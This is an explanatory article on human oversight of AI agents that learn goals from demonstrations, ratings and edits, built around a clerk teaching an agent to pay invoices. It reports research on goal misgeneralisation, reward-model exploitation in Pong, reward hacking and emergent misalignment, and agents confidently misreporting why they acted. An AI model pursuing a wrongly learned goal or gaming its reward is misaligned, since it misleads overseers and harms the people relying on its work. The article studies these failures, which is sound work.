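# How humans oversee AI agents that learn goals from demonstrations and feedback

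## Agents that learn a task from people, and what overseeing them involves

An AI agent is a program that chooses a series of actions towards a goal, on a computer or through a robot's body. Some agents learn a task from a person who shows them how to do it, or who rates and corrects their attempts, without anyone writing the task down in full. The agent infers a goal or a rule from a handful of examples and applies it to cases the person never showed it. Overseeing such an agent means finding out what it has learned, correcting any mistakes in what it has learned, and deciding what it may do without asking.

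Suppose a clerk at a small firm wants an agent to take over paying suppliers' invoices, so she records her screen while she pays three of them. Each time, she opens the invoice, finds the purchase order with the same number, compares the two totals, copies the supplier's bank details into the payment form and presses "pay". All three invoices are for less than £1,000 and come from suppliers the firm has dealt with for years. The next invoice matches a purchase order, but it is for £4,200 and comes from a supplier the firm has never paid. The recording fits both "pay whatever matches an order" and "pay small sums to known suppliers", but the agent would pay this invoice only if it had learned the first rule.

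Each recorded payment is a demonstration, an example of a person doing the task. It is a list of pairs of a state (what the clerk had in front of her) and the action she took in it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "demonstrations" only for data that include the actions, and call data that show only how one state followed another "observations". A video of the clerk's screen, with no log of her keystrokes, is closer to observations. Feedback is any later response to the agent's behaviour, such as a rating, a choice between two attempts, an edit to a draft payment, or a takeover of the mouse. The clerk is both the agent's teacher and its overseer, the person who checks, corrects or approves what it has learned or does.

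An agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. A reward function is a formula that represents the goal by scoring states or outcomes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as an easy case, with a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has such a formula for paying invoices. The inferred rule is the goal, reward function or instruction that the agent has derived from the examples and feedback. It may be a sentence in English or exist only as the combined effect of several million numbers.

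A recorded macro replays the same clicks without inferring a rule. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, make a similar distinction for robots. In classical automation, designers anticipate the variations and prepare a response to each, while an autonomous robot must decide what to do in situations that nobody listed beforehand. The £4,200 invoice is one such situation.

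### Four routes from a person's input to an agent's behaviour

The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is to copy the actions. This is usually called imitation learning, and its basic form is behaviour cloning. The developer adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to the action the person took in each recorded state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the quantity to minimise as the average of −log π(a | h, g), where π is the policy, a the demonstrated action, h what the agent has observed and g the task. The penalty is about 0.1 if the policy gives the clerk's actual click a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives that click a probability of 0.1.

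The method assumes, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, that the expert acts optimally, so it treats the total the clerk misread in the second recording as correct. A policy can also match the recordings almost perfectly and still fail when it runs. According to *Physical AI*, success then depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the agent meets. The clerk never mistyped an account number while recording, so no demonstration shows the bank's error message or how to respond to it. As overseer, she can watch what the agent does and compare it with what she would have done, but there is no goal for her to inspect, because the method never computes one.

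Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings and looks for a goal, expressed as a reward function, that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the change as one from *how* an expert solves a task to *why* she acts as she does.

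The developer picks a family of reward functions, such as weighted sums of whether the totals match, whether the supplier is new and how many seconds were spent. The algorithm tries some weights, works out how a person with those priorities would behave, compares the result with the recordings and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. Many versions allow for human inconsistency by assuming that the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted future reward. Under this assumption, the person usually but not always picks the better action. If the clerk spends forty seconds on each invoice looking up the purchase order, a reward function that counts only speed treats that time as an error in every recording. Adding a penalty for payments without a matching order explains the lookups, so the algorithm gives that penalty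 more weight.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A clerk could review a reward function with three named weights, and might object on noticing that "the supplier is new" counts for nothing. Nobody can review 360 million parameters that way. Even a short formula needs care, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour and, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns, the one the algorithm selects may not be the person's own.

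Both routes need someone who can perform the task. Plenty of people can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one, let alone with a simulated robot's joints, and reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

- The policy acts in a game or a simulated body, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that a second neural network, the reward model, predicts.
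- The system picks pairs of clips of that behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a person marks which is better, or that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
- The reward model learns to predict those choices, and its new predictions go back to the policy.

The link between reward and choice is a formula. Add up the predicted reward over clip A and call it R(A), and do the same for clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

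exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If two clips have equal sums, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of one point raises the leading clip's chance to 73%. Christiano and colleagues then assumed that the person answers at random in 10% of cases, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under this assumption, the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the lead. Their contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison and between half an hour and five hours for a task. Developers of language models have used the same kind of feedback on text, with annotators ranking a model's written responses, as Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*.

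When an agent learns a task from people, its overseer sees many small samples of its behaviour but no rule that describes it. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that the overseer saw around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. The system chose the samples for her by training several reward models and sending her the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This method was crude and made the results worse in some tasks.

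In a fourth approach, a language model looks at a recording, or at an edit the person has made, and writes down what the person seems to want. The agent then works from that text. OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill are commercial versions. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a research system in which a recorder stores screen video, mouse and keyboard events and, where it can, the names of buttons. An agent reads the task description and the log, opens the images and video segments it needs, and drafts a procedure. It then returns to the recording to check anything unclear and revises the draft. Its instructions are to replace the particulars of the demonstration with general descriptions and to keep selection rules, the order of steps, stop conditions and checks that the job is done.

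In the clerk's case, most of the generalising happens in that replacement. The agent can replace "£640" with "the invoice total" or "an amount under £1,000", and she hasn't told it which to use. The agent in *Work2Skill* does not try out the procedure while writing it, and the automatic check at the end covers only the file's structure and the use of the required tools, not whether the procedure is correct. Such procedures still raised the average scores of four different models on a set of office tasks by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100, though these were the same tasks that people had demonstrated.

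The same method works from corrections. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans and writes emails for its user, has a language model describe each edit in a sentence. In the sample description in the model's instructions, the user removed Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact but kept others, such as Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members". The user only deleted two names, so the remark about faculty is a guess at her reason, and it is the part that would apply to the next list.

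When an agent learns a task from people, the overseer can sometimes read a description of the task and change it. *UI-Mate* (2026) turns a recording into named subtasks that the user can revise, and stores the user's edits separately from the model's output so that neither overwrites the other. Such a text is a stated rule, meaning the inferred rule as written out for the overseer. It may not match the operative rule, which is the regularity that the agent's behaviour follows. The text can also lack information that the recording didn't capture. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on old office software, lists what a screen video may miss: keyboard shortcuts, typing that never appears on screen, and whatever the expert took for granted.

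### Checking, correcting and approving

Checking means finding out what the agent has learned or done. The clerk can read the written procedure, try the agent on a dummy invoice, or go through last week's payments, none of which changes the agent. Correcting means telling or showing the agent what it should have done instead. For example, she reverses the £4,200 payment and writes "ask me about new suppliers". The scope of a correction is the set of future cases it applies to. The scope of hers is vague because it's unclear whether a supplier is still new on its second invoice. Approving means giving permission for one payment, a rule, or a class of future payments, such as everything under £500 from suppliers on a list. Approval changes what the agent may do, but not necessarily what it has learned.

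These acts get mixed up in daily work. A clerk who clicks "approve" forty times has approved forty payments but may not have checked any of them. If she fixes a wrong amount in a draft payment and then sends it, she has corrected and approved that payment, but she has not given permission for the next one. Silence from an overseer who could have objected differs from all of these acts, although a system's designers may choose to count it as approval.

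### What developers do when they oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 software developers oversee the coding agents they use at work, whereas most writing on human oversight of AI prescribes what people should do. The researchers interviewed each developer by video for about an hour in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, sorted the answers into themes and identified four forms of oversight work.

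A priori control means setting the agent's permissions and giving it standing instructions before handing over any task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another called the file of base instructions in his code repository his most important asset and revised it constantly, while others left the default settings alone. In co-planning, developers draft a plan with the agent before work starts. They break the task into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they mean. Live monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it when it goes off course. Review afterwards includes reading the changed code, running tests, or asking another model to judge the result.

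Developers talked most about reviewing agents' work and rarely monitored it live. Two had found it hard to steer an agent back once it had gone wrong, and one of them stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started over instead. The researchers guess that live monitoring was unnecessary because the tasks were small. In production work, an agent often ran for less than a minute. During review, asking an agent to fix one fault can change code elsewhere, and the developer then feels obliged to read everything again.

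This evidence is early and narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers were also heavy users who understand software, and they gave their agents written prompts rather than recordings to learn from. Questions about what happened before, during and after a task shaped the four forms of oversight, which Dhanorkar and colleagues present as a useful way to organise the answers, not an exact picture of practice. The forms also apply to the invoices, where a clerk could set a payment cap at the bank, talk through the written steps, watch the screen and check Friday's statement. However, it is unknown whether clerks would divide their effort in the same way.

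### What learning from people adds

A developer who has written "do not touch the billing module" can check the agent's work against that instruction. In its tests, *LegacyWorld* paired each recording, which specifies how someone attempts the work, with a separate statement of the task and the correct end state. The clerk supplied only a recording, so she has to judge a generalisation that the agent made on its own, and she may not have an answer ready herself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge, in their account of writing assistants, that users may not be fully aware of all their preferences. The clerk may never have needed a policy on new suppliers before the £4,200 invoice arrived.

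When an agent learns from feedback, the overseer's responses also train it. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) survey systems in which robots learn from a person's corrections and ratings during a run. They note that teachers are inconsistent, make mistakes and have to adapt to a learner that keeps changing. If an overseer approves a bad payment by mistake, that payment goes through, and if the agent learns from approvals, the mistake can also affect how it handles later payments.

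For each new document, the writing assistant built by Gao and colleagues looks up the most similar earlier ones, merges the preferences stored for them into one description, and writes a draft to fit. If the user changes the draft substantially, a language model writes a new preference that would explain the changes. If she changes little or nothing, the system stores the preference it just used as the right one for that kind of document. The researchers say there is "no distinction between training and testing", so a draft she sends unread is recorded the same way as one she read and liked. Their experiments could not show the effect of unread drafts, because GPT-4 played the user and compared every draft with the user's preference before deciding whether to edit.

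An overseer also may not know which of her responses the system learns from. *DoubleAgents* instructs its model to learn format and style from a user's edits to emails, and to ignore changes to content such as a specific date. A user who corrects the same wrong date every week may wrongly think the system is learning from those edits.

Stopping human feedback can also affect an agent's behavior. When Leike and colleagues stopped it early in training, the agent kept exploring, and the reward model sometimes overestimated the reward for situations that no one had given feedback on. An agent playing the video game Pong ended up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely because the model scored an endless rally above winning the point.

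### Three hard cases

So far the clerk has been attentive and competent, with something in front of her to examine. Often one of these is missing.

Inattention is the most common failing, and among the developers it was partly deliberate. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did tended to skim. Skimming does little harm when a task lasts forty seconds and a test suite then checks the result. A clerk with four hundred invoices a month has no test suite, and her agent will learn from her inattention if it treats drafts she never opened as good ones.

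Overseers find it harder to notice their own lack of expertise. In the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer had shipped a feature in the programming language Go a month after he knew none of the language. He had read every line, and they "looked legit". Another said that she usually has to trust the model when it uses a code library she doesn't know. An agent can learn from non-experts' comparisons when anyone can recognise success, as with a backflip. But a clerk who does not know the tax rule for a foreign supplier's invoice can watch the agent closely and still approve the wrong payment.

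Cloned policies and reward models are usually neural networks, so the people who train them by example can't read the learned rule from the parameters. A written procedure is readable, but the agent may act on a different rule. At least five of the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to how it had worked. Another reported that the agent was wrong about why it had done something about one time in ten, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

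## Why examples do not settle the rule

The clerk's three recorded payments, all small and all to known suppliers, fit several rules. Suppose the agent considers three candidates, each of which also requires a matching purchase order:

- Rule A: pay if the invoice is for less than £1,000.
- Rule B: pay if the supplier is on file.
- Rule C: pay only if the invoice is for less than £1,000 and the supplier is on file.

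Suppose too that, of every 100 invoices with a matching order, 50 are for less than £1,000, 40 come from suppliers on file and 25 meet both conditions. Rules A and C then lead to different actions on the 25 small invoices from suppliers not on file, and rules B and C on the 15 larger invoices from suppliers on file. The recording contains no distinguishing cases like these, meaning situations in which two candidate rules call for different actions.

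An agent could still work out how probable each rule is. It would give each rule a probability before seeing the recording (the prior), multiply it by the chance of getting these examples if that rule were the clerk's, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1 (the posteriors). If the agent has no reason to favour any rule, each prior is 1/3. The chance of getting these examples depends on how the invoices came to be in the recording.

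Perhaps the clerk recorded herself handling the next three invoices in her tray. She would have paid all three under any of the rules, so each rule keeps its probability of 1/3. Recording another hundred small invoices from known suppliers would not change these probabilities.

Or perhaps she picked the examples at random from the invoices she would pay. Under rule A she had 50 to pick from, so the chance of picking these three is (1/50)³, or 8 in a million. Under rule B it is (1/40)³, about 16 in a million, and under rule C it is (1/25)³, or 64 in a million. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the last column below.

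| Rule | Invoices covered, out of 100 | Probability if the invoices simply arrived | Probability if she picked at random from those she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: under £1,000 | 50 | 33% | 9% |
| B: supplier on file | 40 | 33% | 18% |
| C: both | 25 | 33% | 73% |

(The sum allows her to pick the same invoice twice. Ruling that out moves the figures by about one percentage point.)

Rule C becomes more probable because a clerk who was free to show large invoices or new suppliers would probably have shown one. With ten such examples instead of three, its probability would be 99%. If the agent also considered "pay whatever matches an order", which covers all 100 invoices, that rule would have a probability of about 1%. Suppose a £300 invoice then arrives from a new supplier, which should be paid only under rule A. From the same recording, the agent can conclude that the chance the clerk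 wants it paid is either one in three or one in eleven.

The clerk may have done neither of these things. People who make a training video tend to choose cases in which nothing will go wrong, so she might have chosen small invoices from familiar suppliers. She would then have picked from the same 25 invoices whichever rule she follows, and the probability of each of the three rules would be 1/3 again. An agent that assumed she picked at random would wrongly be 73% sure of rule C.

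Every learning method makes some assumption of this kind, whether or not its developer thought about it. Behaviour cloning scores the clerk's action given the invoice in front of her, so it infers nothing from the invoices she left out. A language model that writes a procedure from the recording uses no such scoring formula, so its assumptions are hard to identify.

People learning from others take account of how the examples were chosen, but not reliably. A 2007 experiment found that learners generalise more narrowly when an example of a category comes from a knowledgeable teacher. Lewis and Frank retested the result in five experiments and found the same effect, but smaller. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, directly tested the preference for narrower rules. People showed it more often when they knew that the examples came from within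 the category, but still not consistently. A clerk who leaves new suppliers out of her recording as a hint couldn't count on a human trainee to take the hint.

### Reward functions that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning runs into the same difficulty when it looks for a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call it the consistent reward set and define it as

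CRS(π) = {R | π ∈ OPT(R)},

where π is the policy and OPT(R) is the set of policies that collect as much reward as possible under the reward function R.

For the invoices, let the reward for paying be w₀ + w₁ (if the invoice is small) + w₂ (if the supplier is known), and let the reward for holding an invoice back be 0. Paying a small invoice from a known supplier is optimal whenever

w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.

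The recording establishes nothing else about the three weights, because its three invoices are alike in both respects and all give the same inequality. The weights (−1, 2, 0), (−1, 0, 2) and (−1.5, 1, 1) all satisfy it, and they produce rules A, B and C respectively. Multiplying any of these sets of weights by ten does not change the behaviour.

The weights (0, 0, 0) satisfy it too. If every action earns nothing, paying is as good as any other action, so the all-zero reward function belongs to the consistent reward set of every policy. Brown and colleagues point out that an agent optimising it could do anything. A reward function can therefore explain the clerk's behaviour perfectly and still be useless as a guide to what she wants. Brown and colleagues define a narrower aligned reward set, which contains only reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal under the person's own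 reward function too.

More varied examples would shrink the set. If the clerk also recorded a payment of £300 to a new supplier, that would add the inequality w₀ + w₁ ≥ 0, which the weights for rules B and C do not satisfy. But some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited recordings. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function is partially identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind can only narrow it down to a group of candidates.

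One source of such groups is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. If Φ is 1 when the purchase order is open and 0 otherwise, the agent gains a little reward when it opens an order and loses it when it closes the order. Over a whole run the additions cancel, so the best policy stays the same. An overseer who read the reward function would see a bonus for opening purchase orders and might object to it, although it has no effect on what the agent does.

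Comparisons between clips can reveal more than demonstrations. Suppose people's errors follow exactly the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, in which the chance of preferring a clip depends on how much more total reward it has than the other. Then unlimited comparisons of every possible clip, down to single steps, would determine the reward for everything that can happen. A person who never made a mistake would reveal less, because her answers would give only the order of the clips, while the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two clips are in reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, and nobody compares every possible clip. If people compare only complete runs from an ordinary starting point, their answers again cannot reveal potential shaping.

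Much of this ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result for that purpose. By that standard, most of the sources they studied are good enough for finding an optimal policy, provided that the agent works in the environment it learned in. (Error-free comparisons are an exception when the outcomes of actions are uncertain.)

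Reward functions that fit the same examples equally well can disagree when the environment changes. Suppose a bank accepts 90% of the payments a clerk sends and rejects 10%. One reward function gives 1 for an accepted payment and −1 for a rejected one. Another gives 0.5 for an accepted payment and 3.5 for a rejected one. Under both, sending a payment is worth 0.8 on average, so no record of the clerk's choices at this bank can distinguish them. If the clerk's firm moves to a bank that rejects half of its payments, the average falls to 0 under the first reward function but rises to 2 under the second, which would give an agent reason to keep sending payments that bounce. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's consequences differ between two environments, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action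 that value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as they do in this example.

### Telling a person's goals from her mistakes

So far the clerk has paid exactly the invoices she meant to pay, but in the second recording she misread a total and paid an invoice that did not match its order. An agent learning her goal has to decide whether that payment was part of the goal or a mistake.

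Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine this decision in its most general form. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p, the planner, is whatever turns her goals into actions, including her biases and slips. An agent that watches her for long enough may learn her policy π exactly. It then needs a pair for which p(R) = π, but such a pair exists for every reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. The clerk's clicks would be the same whether she wants correct payments and sometimes misreads totals, or wants the firm to lose money and is hopeless at bringing that about.

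The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints out a description of the thing. Their argument that this does not help runs as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can run the planner on the reward function and obtain the policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
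2. Some absurd pairs take only a few more lines to write than the policy. In one, the clerk has no goals and simply behaves as she does. In another, her only goal is to perform, at each moment, the very action she performs.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible pair has to record how often she misreads totals, on which kinds of invoice and by how much. That makes it longer.
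5. Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible pair costs almost nothing. The result is a clerk who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always acts against her own wishes.

An agent that looked only for the simplest explanation would therefore prefer an absurd account to a sensible one, and would have no reason to choose the sensible account over its reverse. More observation would not help, because the agent already predicts the person's behavior perfectly.

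Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about absurd and reversed pairs, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, but their arguments for the fourth step are mostly qualitative. They note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, that the same person changes her mind about it, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for inferring goals from behaviour. The argument seems right to that extent, but it concerns an agent that relies on observation and simplicity alone, and no system in practical use does that.

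### Ways round the ambiguity

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An agent that learns from people also needs some normative assumptions.

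The common formula in which the chance of an action is proportional to exp Q is one such assumption. It makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones, which works well enough for a single misread total but badly for habits. If she never checks the currency of a foreign invoice, the formula treats each omission as a separate chance mistake, so a long run of them is very unlikely, and the agent will tend to conclude that she doesn't care about currencies. A developer who knows about the habit can build it into the planner, but has to learn about it from somewhere other than the recordings.

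Richer data also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show how to resolve the ambiguity when the same person demonstrates the same goal under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A discount factor expresses how much later rewards count, so an observer would have to see the clerk both when she is thinking of the month's accounts and when she only wants to clear her desk. Their result covers problems with entropy regularisation, which assumes a particular way in which the person spreads her choices over good and less good actions. The richer data can resolve the ambiguity because this assumption already answers the question about her mistakes.

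The person can also respond to what the agent has inferred. *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method in which the agent explains its reward model during learning, a human tester judges the explanations, and the agent adjusts the probabilities it assigns to candidate reward models. Ideally, this catches a wrong candidate before the agent acts on it. The method still needs a tester who can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

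A more modest aim is to get the behaviour right without finding the rule. Rules A, B and C agree on 60 of every 100 invoices. All three require paying the 25 small ones from known suppliers and holding back the 35 large ones from new suppliers. An agent that is unsure of the rule can handle those 60 and leave the other 40 to the clerk. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a more general version from Brown's own research, in which the agent optimises its behaviour over several possible reward functions at once to hedge against its uncertainty.

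The more rules the agent considers, the more decisions hedging leaves to the clerk. If the agent adds "pay whatever matches an order" to its list, the candidate rules give the same result for only the 25 small invoices from known suppliers, and the clerk has to decide the other 75. A short list reduces her workload, but hedging gives no protection if the correct rule is missing from the list.

### "It did well on the examples, so it learned the goal"

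Most overseers do none of this. They watch the agent handle some cases correctly and conclude that it has understood. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. On the examples, the agent did what the overseer wanted.
2. Only an agent that had learned her goal would have done that.
3. An agent that has learned her goal will achieve it in new cases.
4. So the agent will do what she wants in new cases.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The clerk can check the first premise by going through the payments. The second is false for her invoices, because an agent that follows rule A, B or C handles all three recorded invoices perfectly. It would also get a perfect score on the next 25 small invoices from known suppliers, whichever of the rules it followed.

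Someone could weaken the second premise and claim only that an agent that does well on the examples has *probably* learned the goal. Whether this is true depends on which rules training tends to produce when several would score equally well. Between 2021 and 2022, two research groups studied this question, mostly with agents trained by reinforcement learning on a correct reward. Those agents had an advantage over the clerk's because their training scored each attempt by the intended goal.

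Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. The rule it had learned was closer to "go right" than to "get the coin".

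This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the definition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise the failure is one of ability. For example, when the researchers turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Such a breakdown counts against the third premise of the overseer's argument, while goal misgeneralisation counts against the second. Goal misgeneralisation is often worse for the overseer, because an agent with the wrong goal can efficiently pay the wrong people, while a stuck agent makes no payments. The definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

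Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it collected every key before opening the remaining chests.

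Two of the examples from Shah and colleagues are closer to the clerk's situation. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. A partner that knew the order accompanied it during training, and the agent learned to copy the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe that it lost points with every wrong sphere. The researchers intended the agent to learn to visit the spheres in the right order, but following the partner had worked just as well while the partner was right.

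Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was given ten written examples instead of further training. In each example, a computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown letters in a sum, then gave the answer. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns. But when the sum was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables, so in this case the examples outweighed a rule stated in words.

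Adding training examples that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one can partly fix these failures. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. In the maze, though, the agent still relied on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area near the corner. Even when training includes distinguishing examples, they may have little effect. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world with monsters, where it could also pick up shields. Episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Its training had included the information that only apples earn reward, but an agent that prioritized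 shields too highly lost little reward by ignoring it. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

Langosco and colleagues had to infer the agents' rules from behaviour, just as the agents had inferred theirs from training. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour one explanation over the other. An overseer who notices that her agent follows the wrong rule may still not know which wrong rule it is, which is a reason to choose test cases where the candidate rules would lead to different behaviour.

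These agents are old by AI standards, and most operated in simple games. More recently, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared two training objectives to see how training might prevent the failure. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent that fails only in rare situations loses little on average, and approximate training may never correct it. The alternative minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Pursuing the wrong goal in a rare situation then counts in full. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under the first objective but not under the second. In its experiments, agents trained on randomly varied grid-worlds misgeneralised. Current regret-based methods did better, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. The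 method needs a simulator that can generate the rare situations, which a clerk with three recordings does not have.

Researchers have found a related problem in language models, called emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples) in one narrow domain, a model behaves badly across many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralisation as a case of models generalising in unintended ways. It lists harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated) among the domains that produce it. The comparison is loose because examples of harmful advice are bad in themselves, whereas the coin was always the right target and the clerk's payments were mostly correct. In each case, though, a narrow set of examples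 left open how broad a lesson the system would learn. The paper also cites a 2023 result that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training too, so an overseer could check every example, find nothing wrong, and still get a model that behaves worse on subjects the examples never covered.

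## Checking by reading the rule the agent has written

The clerk can't tell which rule the agent follows by watching it pay small invoices from known suppliers, because rules A, B and C all produce those payments. If the agent writes down its rule and she reads "pay if the invoice is for less than £1,000", she can see that the agent has ignored the supplier.

Agents that learn from recordings often write what they have learned into a file that developers call a skill. The file is in ordinary language, with a name and a short description at the top, and an agent loads it when starting a matching task. The clerk can read and edit the file without knowing how to program.

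### From a recording to a saved skill

*Record & Replay* is a feature of OpenAI's Codex agent for Mac computers. The user chooses "Record a skill" from a menu, adds any helpful context to a suggested prompt and gives permission to record. Then she does the task while Codex captures her actions and the contents of her windows. When she stops, Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. To use the skill, she starts a new conversation, asks for it and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the file to upload.

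OpenAI advises users to explain their goal, and which inputs might vary, before they start recording. Afterwards they should refine the draft to include "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. The clerk's most important decision point is whether to pay at all, but nothing on her screen showed it because she paid all three invoices. OpenAI's instructions don't describe a separate step in which the user accepts or rejects the draft.

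Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes a step where the user can read what the agent has written before saving it. The "Record a skill" feature in the Mac version of the Claude app captures the user's screen, clicks, typing and voice for up to about ten minutes. Claude reviews the recording and proposes a skill on a card, which the user can save or dismiss. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, the card proposes changes to that skill instead. The user has to expand a part of the card labelled "Content" to read the text, and the instructions mention nothing that would stop them from saving a skill unread.

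Anthropic suggests that users talk while they record, because the screen can't show why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. If the clerk says "we've used this firm for years" while paying the second invoice, Claude has evidence for a rule about suppliers that her clicks didn't provide. Anthropic keeps only a set of screenshots afterwards, not the video or audio. Someone who reviews the skill six months later can compare it with screenshots of the three payments, but not with what the clerk said about them.

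The description at the top of the file deserves as much attention as the steps. Claude uses this description, which can't exceed 200 characters, to decide when to load the skill. If it reads "Handles supplier payments", Claude might load the clerk's skill for a deposit or a refund, although she demonstrated neither.

Neither company's instructions include figures on how often the drafts are right. *Work2Skill* gives measurements for a research system of the same kind, based on 350 recordings of people working on a computer, about eight and a half hours in total. The recorded tasks include 64 office and everyday jobs from a test called MyPCBench and 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a broader test of computer use. The researchers discarded any recording that omitted a key operation or ended in the wrong state, so the agent never had to learn from a mistake like the clerk's misread total.

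The system's written policy also says that the drafting agent must not turn one observed value into a universal requirement, and that it must add a check or state a limitation wherever the recording is unclear. If the agent followed that policy with the clerk's recording, it would write that the three payments don't show how to handle large invoices or new suppliers, and she would learn more from that statement than from any of the steps.

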